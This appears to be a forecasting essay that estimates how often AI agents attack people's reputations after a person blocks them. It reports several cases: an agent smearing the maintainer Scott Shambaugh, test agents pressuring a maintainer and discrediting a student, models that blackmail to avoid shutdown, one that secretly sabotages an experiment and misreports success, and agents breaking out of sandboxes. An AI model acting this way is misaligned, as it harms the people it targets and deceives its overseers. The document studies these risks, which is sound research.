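Election campaigns come close to a natural test of the ceiling, because the number of candidates and parties changes little from one election to the next. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) gives a count that puts spending on such ads for the 2026 US midterm elections at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies at most about $62,000 in 2024. Growth in the number of potential attackers cannot explain an increase of that size.

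Campaign spending on AI-made ads is a poor measure of the number of harmful statements, though. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the uses ranged from replacing stock footage to deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. Even if every video had attacked somebody, 220 would be a tiny number of statements. The videos matter because campaigns can pay to show them to many people.

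Many of these ads probably replaced ones that campaigns would otherwise have filmed. An attack ad made with AI adds one to the count of harmful AI statements, but it adds little harm if the campaign would have made the same accusation anyway. The same is true of a review that an angry customer would otherwise have written by hand. A forecast of AI statements will therefore overstate the additional harm from instructed attacks more than the harm from confabulated statements, which nobody would have made without the AI.

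### One instruction, many recipients

Agents can raise the last factor in the chain, because they can distribute an accusation as well as write it. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then invited twenty researchers to try to make them misbehave. These agents ran on OpenClaw, as did the agent that attacked Shambaugh, possibly on its operator's orders.

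In one test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and invented an emergency in which a named person was trying to harm the owner and others. She asked the agent to spread the warning as widely as possible. It emailed its full contact list and tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the post failed because of an unrelated account suspension. Within minutes, several people it had emailed contacted the researcher about the warning.

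The case is an instructed attack even though the person who gave the instruction was not the agent's operator. Attackers may not need their own AI account if they can take control of someone else's agent. A forecast based only on a company's registered users would miss attackers without accounts.

It was a single demonstration, and the agents refused other requests. One would not forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher reframed the request, and another would not pass a malicious message on to other agents. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Refusals protect much less against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

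The email counts as one statement with many readers. But the researcher had also told the agent to ask other agents to write about the accusation on Moltbook. If they had done so in their own words, each post would have been a new statement, and the number of statements resulting from that one instruction would have depended on how many agents received the request and agreed to it.

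## How many agents run, and how often a person blocks them

For instrumental targeting, exposure is the number of times a person's decision blocks an agent that is free to respond. It depends on five factors:

**exposure = agents × tasks per agent × obstacles per task × share of obstacles that are an identifiable person's decision × share of agents that can publish or send messages without approval**

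Here is the chain with an assumed value for each factor:

> 1 million agents × 100 tasks a year × 0.5 obstacles × 10% × 10% = 500,000 occasions a year

The agents meet 50 million obstacles, and 5 million of these are decisions made by a person. In 500,000 of those cases, the agent could publish something about that person before anyone checked it. This figure doesn't measure how often an agent does so.

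The last two shares have to describe the agents that get blocked. An agent with wide permissions may also take on harder tasks and deal with more strangers. If so, multiplying overall averages gives too low a number.

### Why the number of agents says little

The number of agents, the first factor, is of little use in the forecast without the other four. A company could run 10,000 agents that only sort its own files, and a person would almost never refuse them anything, while 100 agents that submit articles to an online encyclopedia all day would constantly meet editors who can reject their work.

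What counts as one agent is also unclear. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million of them in early 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts controlling them all, an average of 88 agents per account. Anyone could register more with a simple loop. Activity was also uneven, with four accounts at one point writing 32% of all comments.

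Some of these "agents" were in effect people. OpenClaw activates agents on a timer, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post irregularly. To measure this, Li, at Tsinghua University, divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.1, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give more than 1. Li treated accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced.

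Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% looked human-influenced, 15.3% looked autonomous, and the rest were unclear. These are shares of accounts, so they don't show that people were behind 54.8% of the activity.

A shutdown of the site provided a partial check, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners chose what the agents posted. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that only 15–20% of active posters had some human steering, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. The autonomous share of Moltbook accounts could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. Attacks that an owner prompts are instructed attacks, so a forecaster who counts every account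 as an agent will overstate the exposure for instrumental targeting.

### Counts of agents at work

The largest count comes from GitHub, the biggest site for hosting code. Programmers there propose changes to a project through *pull requests*, which the project's maintainers can merge or turn down. Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That was about six times as many as in March, and the agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true number is higher.

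Many of these requests never reach a stranger. GitHub's totals generally include private projects, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes, and the reviewer there is usually a colleague of whoever started the agent. Amplifying's tracker found about 138,000 requests carrying an agent's mark on an average weekday in a period starting in May 2026. GitHub's September figure works out to 3.7 million a day, roughly 26 times as many. Rapid growth since May explains part of the gap, and private projects and unmarked requests probably explain much of the rest. Agents are also less common in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. AI World (2026) examined a million such projects and found that the share of contributions with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

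There is no comparable count of self-hosted agents, which people run on their own machines. OpenClaw is the best known, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covers its latest major version. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a summary of a blog post, reports more than 390,000 GitHub stars and more than 135,000 publicly exposed copies. Stars are only bookmarks. The second figure covers copies that strangers could reach over the internet, so it leaves out well-secured copies and may include abandoned ones. Users have also moved to newer programs such as NanoClaw and Hermes Agent. A forecaster could assume a few hundred thousand self-hosted agents, but no measurement supports that number.

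### What agents may do without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best evidence on the last factor in the chain. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls*, single actions such as running code or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on its model Claude. Claude then labelled each one. The study, published in February, found that:

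- almost half of the tool calls were in software engineering
- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer

The true share could be higher or lower than 73%. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats the figure as an upper bound. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it, which would make the true share higher.

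The 0.8% figure describes what agents did, but the chain needs the share of agents that were allowed to publish freely. A task can also involve many tool calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible actions will cluster in a few kinds of work. An attack on someone's reputation also may not look irreversible, since the agent's operator can delete a blog post.

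Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have to approve every action by default, but they can switch this off. New users switched approval off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were still watching.

Agents are also working alone for longer. A turn is the time from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though it has since fallen slightly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns matter more for this forecast, because an agent that stops after 45 seconds to ask its user has little opportunity to quarrel with anyone else.

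### Rejected code

Refusing a pull request is the best-measured way people block agents. Much of the research uses AIDev, which *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) describes as a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents made in 116,211 projects. These pull requests all date from the first seven months of 2025 or shortly before, and agents now open more than a hundred times as many in a single month.

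Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, took 11,048 closed requests from popular AIDev projects and found that 4,274 of them, or 39%, were rejected. "Rejected" here means only that the request closed without a merge. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, and Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, used the same dataset but got quite different rates:

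| Pull requests | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| By agents, projects with at least 500 stars (Peralta and colleagues) | 39% |
| By agents, projects with at least 100 stars (Nakashima and colleagues) | 23% |
| Bug fixes by four agents (Abujadallah and colleagues) | 46% |
| By humans, projects with at least 100 stars (Nakashima and colleagues) | 17% |

Much of the spread comes from which agents each study included. Abujadallah and colleagues left out OpenAI's Codex, which made two thirds of the agent requests in Nakashima and colleagues' data. In that data, projects accepted 85.8% of Codex's requests, slightly more than the 82.6% they accepted from humans, but only about 55% of those from GitHub's Copilot and the agent Devin.

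A rejection adds to the exposure only if an identifiable person made the decision. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected requests. In 35.7% of them, the agent had clearly failed, for instance because its code did not pass the project's automatic tests. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another request, going without a response for a long time, or being opened only as a test. The remaining 33.1% were closed for no visible reason.

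Nakashima and colleagues could explain even fewer rejections. They read 109 rejected requests for each of the five agents and found no explanation for 69%. The figure for human contributors was only slightly lower, at 62%, so maintainers evidently close many requests without comment whoever wrote them. Inactivity accounted for 7.5% and experiments or test runs for about 3%. In the remaining 20% or so, the discussion gave some other sign of why the request had closed. Requests were not always closed by someone else, since one contributor withdrew an oversized request with an apology and promised to split it into smaller ones.

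It is unclear how many agent requests receive a human comment. Peralta and colleagues removed requests without one and lost only 1,249 of 11,048, which suggests that 89% had one. Yet a third of the rejected requests they then read showed neither comments nor failed tests, so the filter probably let through some requests that no one had reviewed. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) applied a stricter test to 33,596 AIDev requests and found that 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, though some of those accounts may have been bots. Projects merged 57.7% of the requests they accepted within six minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to read them.

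These figures allow a rough estimate for GitHub in September 2026. The number of pull requests and the rejection rate together replace the first three factors of the chain:

> 110 million pull requests × 25% rejected × 20% decided by an identifiable person × 5% by agents free to respond = 275,000 occasions a month

Only the 110 million is a current measurement. The 25% is an assumption, close to the lower of the two general rejection rates from 2025. The 20% is the share of rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample that showed signs of a reason other than inactivity or tests. This share could be much too low, because an agent may be able to see which account closed its request even if the person wrote nothing. It could also be too high, because the person is often the agent's own user.

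The 5% is the weakest number because it depends on how many agents can post without approval and are also still running when the answer arrives. Merged requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, far longer than almost any Claude Code turn. Many coding agents will have stopped by then, and nobody will restart them just to read a refusal. If 20% run without approval and a quarter of those return to check on their request, the result is 5%. Agents that wake up on a timer, as OpenClaw's do, return without being prompted, so they could account for a large part of the exposure even if they open few of the requests.

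If all three assumed shares were three times too high or too low, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 27. The true number of occasions could then be as low as 10,000 a month or as high as 7.4 million.

### Whether agents will meet fewer obstacles

Better models make fewer mistakes, so people should block them somewhat less often. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. AI World also found that the share of contributions rejected in the million projects it covered fell as agents became more common.

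But skill removes only some kinds of obstacle:

| Obstacle | Rarer with better models? | Is there a person to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails automatic tests | Yes | Usually not |
| A reviewer finds a mistake | Yes | Yes |
| The agent lacks a password or permission | No | Sometimes |
| Nobody has time to review the request | No | Usually not |
| The project bans AI contributions | No | Yes, if a maintainer enforces the ban |

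Peralta and colleagues' figures put a rough limit on how far the rejection rate could fall if agents improved. Without the agents' clear mistakes, the rate would have been 25% instead of 39%. If every unexplained rejection was also due to a mistake, agents that made no mistakes would still have had 12% of their pull requests rejected. Agent pull requests grew sixfold in the six months to September 2026, so even if the rejection rate had fallen from 39% to 12% over that period, there would have been almost twice as many rejections at the end as at the start.

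As models improve, the share of obstacles that are a person's decision may rise. Suppose agents meet 80 technical obstacles and 20 human refusals, and better models cut the technical obstacles to 20. The total falls from 100 to 40, but refusals stay at 20, so their share rises from 20% to 50%. A forecaster who lowers the number of obstacles per task without raising this share will predict a drop in exposure that doesn't happen.

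Maintainers rarely refused agents' requests on principle in 2025. Of the 545 rejected agent requests that Nakashima and colleagues read, only one was closed because of distrust of AI-written code. The project's owner threatened to "name and shame" such contributions with a label reading "SLOP". Some requests closed without explanation may have been rejected for the same reason. Russo found that too few projects stated any rule about agents to test whether the rules made a difference. Agents opened far fewer requests then, so these findings are weak evidence of how maintainers behave now. Bans could also reduce exposure if agents read the rules and don't submit requests.

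Missing permissions are more common. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to ask for passwords or access, and another 11% were to get approval. Some safeguards create such obstacles on purpose. According to the company TinyFish, GitHub's cloud agent can't merge its own pull requests by default. This gives people control over the code, but the agent then needs a human decision each time it finishes a task.

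Reviewers' time is also limited. GitHub recorded 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier, and the number of reviewers probably did not grow as fast. Agents' pull requests also take more work to check, since about 87% of them change several files, compared with 79% of the others. Overloaded maintainers may not answer. In Abujadallah and colleagues' sample of rejected bug fixes, inactivity was the most common identifiable reason for rejection, at 17.3%. When a request is closed for inactivity, the agent meets an obstacle, but no person has decided to block it. The same would be true if projects used bots to filter out agents.

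Agents may also attempt harder tasks as they improve. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 67% of tool calls for highly complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. If these patterns hold, agents will meet more obstacles per task as they take on harder work, and people will supervise them less closely.

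Obstacles are also unevenly distributed across projects. Russo found that differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agent requests waited for an outcome, even after controlling for the agent, the request and visible features of the project. Both wait times and rejections varied more between projects for agents than for humans. A small group of people on projects with strict maintainers could therefore receive a large share of the exposure, which an average across all projects would hide.

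The total number of encounters between agents and people who refuse them will probably increase as long as agent use keeps growing at roughly its 2026 pace. It is much less certain whether the number per task will rise or fall, because no study has tracked people's refusals over time.

### Outside software

Very little is known about how often people block agents in other fields. In Anthropic's sample, customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and business intelligence each made up no more than a few percent of tool calls. The study gives examples of what agents do there, such as sending meeting reminders, sorting customer requests and trading cryptocurrency, but it doesn't report how often a person turned the agents down. There is also no public record like GitHub's, since a clerk who rejects an application or a customer who declines an offer usually does so in private.

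A small share of tasks could still produce most of the refusals. Suppose 50 out of 100 agent tasks are in coding and 3 are in sales. If one coding task in 20 ends with a person's refusal, coding accounts for 2.5 refusals. If each sales task involves writing to ten people and nine decline, sales accounts for 27. Most of those who decline would be private individuals who never chose to be gatekeepers. A sales agent also has to send messages to do its job, so it is more likely than a coding agent to be able to send them without approval for each one.

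Adoption may be slower in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Anthropic points out that people can test code by running it, while checking an agent's work in these other fields may take considerable effort, so people could take longer to trust agents to work alone there. Until companies publish how often people block their agents, a forecaster should estimate software separately and treat every number for other fields as an assumption.

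## How often a blocked agent turns on the person

The rate for instrumental targeting is the probability that an agent acts against a person who has just blocked it. Estimates run from about one in a million in ordinary use to 96% in tests designed to provoke misconduct. Only one well-documented case from ordinary use fits the definition closely, so a forecast depends heavily on that case.

### What a blocked agent can do

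Consider again the invented agent that wants a museum in an online encyclopedia. When the volunteer editor rejects its entry, the agent can:

- submit the entry again, perhaps with changes
- ask the editor or its own operator what to do
- give up and report that the task failed
- find another route, such as a new account or a different encyclopedia
- pressure or disparage the editor, for example by publishing an accusation

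A blocked agent normally makes a harmful statement about a person only if it turns on them. Finding a way around the block can be serious misconduct without harming anyone's reputation. For example, Shaffer Shane and colleagues list an agent that lost its access to Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting.

Persistent agents get more chances to attack, because each retry can lead to another refusal. Let *q* be the chance that a refusal leads to an attack, and *r* the chance that it leads to a retry and a further refusal. Once a task has met its first refusal, the expected number of attacks is

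q + rq + r²q + … = q/(1 − r).

Assuming q is one in 100,000 and r is 80%, there would be five attacks per 100,000 tasks with at least one refusal. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a published rate is per refusal or per task.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Volunteers like Shambaugh maintain matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He had found a way to make it slightly faster and written it up as a "good first issue", a small task that maintainers set aside for newcomers to learn on. He says on The Shamblog that writing up the issue and measuring the gain took him longer than making the change would have.

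An account named crabby-rathbun, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted the code. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed a suspicious series of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile, which pointed to the agent software OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the request on 11 February 2026 because matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood the change. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares several open-source projects' AI policies and finds that only matplotlib's explicitly banned agent accounts and set out consequences.

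The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and of protecting "his little fiefdom". A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

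The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-specific to be worth adding. But the post convinced some people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is informal and covers only people who chose to comment, so it doesn't measure the share of all readers who believed the post.

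Activity records give some evidence about who was in control. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. He later told the Casualty Actuarial Society that somebody could have steered the agent part of the time, but clearly not all of it. The attack took only an hour or two, so the records don't rule out that a person stepped in for that part.

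### The operator's account and the instruction file

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator describes the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and used models from several companies in turn. The operator had told it to find projects, fix bugs, answer comments, and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

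The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and recalled giving only one piece of advice after the angry reactions, "you should act more professional". The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but this statement is the only testimony about whether anyone ordered the attack, and its author is anonymous.

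OpenClaw agents get their personality from SOUL.md, a plain-English file that the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It also included instructions not to be offensive or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". The file had no instruction to punish anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had entered the file, so the agent may have written or changed them.

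The file is mild enough that many people with no wish to hurt anyone could write something similar, so the risk is not limited to malicious operators. But if thousands of agents already run on such files and attacks remain rare, the attack rate is low even among agents with combative personalities. Nobody has published a count of such files or a controlled test of this one.

### Splitting one event between two sources

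Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations of the attack:

| Explanation | Odds | Source it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | 75% | Instrumental targeting |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | Mostly instructed attacks |
| A person posed as an AI agent | 5% | Instructed attacks, or none |

Several facts support the first explanation. The agent researched and published long posts faster than a person could have, and the posts contained obvious fabrications. Its writing differed from the operator's, which had spelling errors and a distinct voice. The agent made no further attacks, which would be odd if someone were using it to cause trouble.

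The main evidence for the second possibility is that the operator had the means and a reason to lie. The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, was anonymous, and might have wanted attention. Someone also stood to make money from a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which appeared within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders are more likely than the operator to have created it.

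For the third explanation, he cites Li's study of Moltbook as evidence that humans often pose as bots there. But agents with attentive owners can also post irregularly, so the irregular posting Li measured is weak evidence that no agent existed.

A forecaster can turn these odds into an expected count. The event adds 0.75 to instrumental targeting and 0.20 to instructed attacks. The remaining 0.05 also goes to instructed attacks if somebody prompted a chatbot by hand, but to neither category if a person wrote the post unaided. Over 20 cases with the same odds, the expected totals would be 15 cases of instrumental targeting, four attacks that an operator ordered or approved, and one by a person posing as an agent.

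The boundaries between these categories are less precise than the percentages. Shambaugh's 20% includes cases where the operator only saw the attack coming and let it happen. The agent chose the victim in those cases, so some of the 20% arguably belongs under instrumental targeting. Reading "don't stand down" as a standing order to retaliate would move some of the 75% to instructed attacks, but that reading seems strained, because the instruction to push back is about arguments and doesn't mention reprisals.

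The odds are also the judgement of one person, the victim. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI systems, concludes that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. A better estimate is unlikely without the agent's full logs.

### What shifts the choice

Supervision was the most obvious gap in Shambaugh's case. The agent reported comments to its operator, but the operator told it to handle them alone. *No One to Blame* also points out that events moved too fast for anyone to intervene after the refusal, so only a rule that a person must approve each post in advance would have stopped this one.

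The type of obstacle probably mattered too. The coding task was easy enough for a beginner, but the agent could not get past a ban on agents by writing better code. It could only give up, find another route or put pressure on the person who enforced the ban. Agents therefore probably turn on people more often after a refusal on principle than after one that explains what to fix, although no experiment has compared the two.

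In tests, how often a blocked agent turns on the person varies widely between models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) placed twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory, with 20 runs for each model. The project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment and restricted its right to post. This is close to the situation considered here, because an identifiable person's decision blocked the agent.

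Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it replaced the data for a training job with zeros and reported a routine success. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs but told the team each time, while Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in only two. Lynch and colleagues counted secret interference, open interference, refusal and compliance. They had no category for attacks on the project lead's reputation, so the study mostly shows how often agents look for another route.

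The ranking of models also changed with the scenario. xAI's Grok 4.3 interfered in three of the 20 laboratory runs, but when a company founder asked for help hiding a suspicious payment, it tampered with records in 19 of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in six. A forecaster therefore can't use a model's score for one kind of misconduct to predict how often it will commit another.

Twenty runs are also far too few to measure rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of them, the 95% interval for its rate of misbehaviour still reaches 16%. Lynch and colleagues add that they developed each scenario by repeatedly testing particular models, which could make those models look worse than the others.

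**Personality instructions** can weaken the effect of a model's training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that a different name detaches the model from the character that its safety training shaped. Operators of self-hosted agents routinely give them new names and personalities, so a company's tests of a model under its own name may underestimate how often such agents misbehave, though this inference rests on an old model and one scenario.

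### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and pressured the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

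One part of this case closely resembles the attack on Shambaugh. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a university student warned the maintainer about the code, and the agent then tried to discredit the student in the public discussion. The student later told Reuters that he had begun to doubt his conclusion, but he checked the code again and confirmed that it was malicious. He did not decide whether to accept the code, but his warning was an obstacle to the agent's goal.

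Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If every run were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. Combining AISI's counts with the nine Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
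| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The 8% average depends on which models AISI tested. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the figure would probably have been closer to 21%, and without Mythos 5 it would have been about 1%.

The runs were not independent either. AISI found that the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity, and that some later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind. One agent's misconduct could therefore make another's more likely. If we assume that the 122 runs give only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval widens to about 3% to 21%.

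Even the wider interval would not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access open. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them wrongly appear to have no permitted solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, though some agents behaved this way even with the right instructions. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive people, and no system monitored their actions in real time.

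Few of the 19 actions were statements about anyone. Most of the actions that AISI and SC Media describe were attempts to gain access, get code accepted or work with other agents. If only the run that targeted the student included statements about a person, the rate of such runs is one in 122, or 0.8%, with an interval that extends to about 4.5%. Even that rate comes from a setting designed to bring out the worst the models could do.

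### The blackmail experiments

Shambaugh's case drew comparisons with experiments from the year before. In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into fictional workplaces where harmful actions would serve their goals. In the best-known scenario, an agent was about to be shut down and replaced, and it could threaten to expose an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported these rates of blackmail:

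| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Shambaugh recounts on The Shamblog that Anthropic considered such scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. This one gave the agent a strong motive and a secret it could use. Agents in ordinary work rarely have both. Agents already meet huge numbers of refusals on GitHub, so 96% would be far too high an estimate of the chance that any given refusal leads to blackmail. Blackmail also differs from a smear because nobody else may ever read a harmful statement if the victim gives in, even though the agent has acted against a person.

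heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the earlier blackmail to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and did not prepare it to act as an agent with tools.

The researchers' attempts to fix this also show why a low score can be misleading. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI turning down opportunities for misconduct. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma worked equally well with much less data, and also led to better results on a broader set of alignment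 tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on situations resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. So a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't show that a model won't turn on a code reviewer.

### How fast a propensity can change

AISI's results for Mythos 5 may already be out of date. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

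Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the new model's release to 9 November, less than four months after the AISI incident. If attacks on people fell as much as sandbox violations did, a forecast that multiplied growing agent numbers by Mythos 5's rate would have been wrong by more than a factor of ten within months. There is no evidence that attacks fell that much, because the sandbox measure concerns access to files and credentials. New models also replace old ones gradually, and operators who host their own agents can keep running them on an old model indefinitely.

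Part of the improvement could come from models recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 let a belief that it was being tested shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

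An experiment on an older model suggests that recognizing a test can make a model less likely to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues cite work in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being tested, and its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

However, test awareness at the rate found in the audit would not explain the whole fall in sandbox violations. If Mythos 5.2 also recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests, and never broke the rules in those, its violation rate in the other 57% would be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or 5.4%. That is still only about a seventh of Mythos 5's 39%. This conclusion would change if Mythos 5.2 recognised a much higher share of the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic has not published that share.

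### The search for further cases

No other case from ordinary use closely matches Shambaugh's. In November 2026, nine months after the attack, Matias asked for examples of harassment by agents and linked to only one, Shambaugh's.

Other incidents are only partly relevant. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. In May 2026, they began making some of their edits under a name that looked identical to an administrator's. This could have harmed the administrator by making him seem responsible for their edits, but Moody does not suggest that he had blocked the agents or that they accused him of anything. The incident is better evidence that agents will misuse a person's identity than that they will attack a person's reputation.

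Searches of a company's own records could find cases that never reached the news, but the resulting rate depends heavily on which records the company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access, a rate of 21 per million. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found all four cases and no others as serious, a rate of 0.008 per million. The second rate is more than 2,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts offered little opportunity for such an incident.

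The comparison applies directly to agents that someone has refused, although neither rate concerns statements about people and the search looked for a different kind of misconduct. A forecaster can learn little from a count of attacks without knowing how many of the agents in the denominator could have carried one out.

### A rate from one event

The simplest estimate for ordinary use divides the known attack by a number of refusals. The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Peralta and colleagues' rejection rate, 38.7% before rounding, implies about 361,000 rejections if it holds for the whole dataset:

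> 1 attack ÷ 361,000 rejections = 2.8 attacks per million rejections

With a single event, chance alone makes this very uncertain. The standard model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of attacks is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^−λ. The two ends of a 95% interval are the values of λ at which one attack would be surprisingly many or surprisingly few:

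- **Lower end:** the chance of at least one attack is 2.5%, so 1 − e^−λ = 0.025 and λ = 0.025.
- **Upper end:** the chance of at most one attack is 2.5%, so e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.025 and λ = 5.57.

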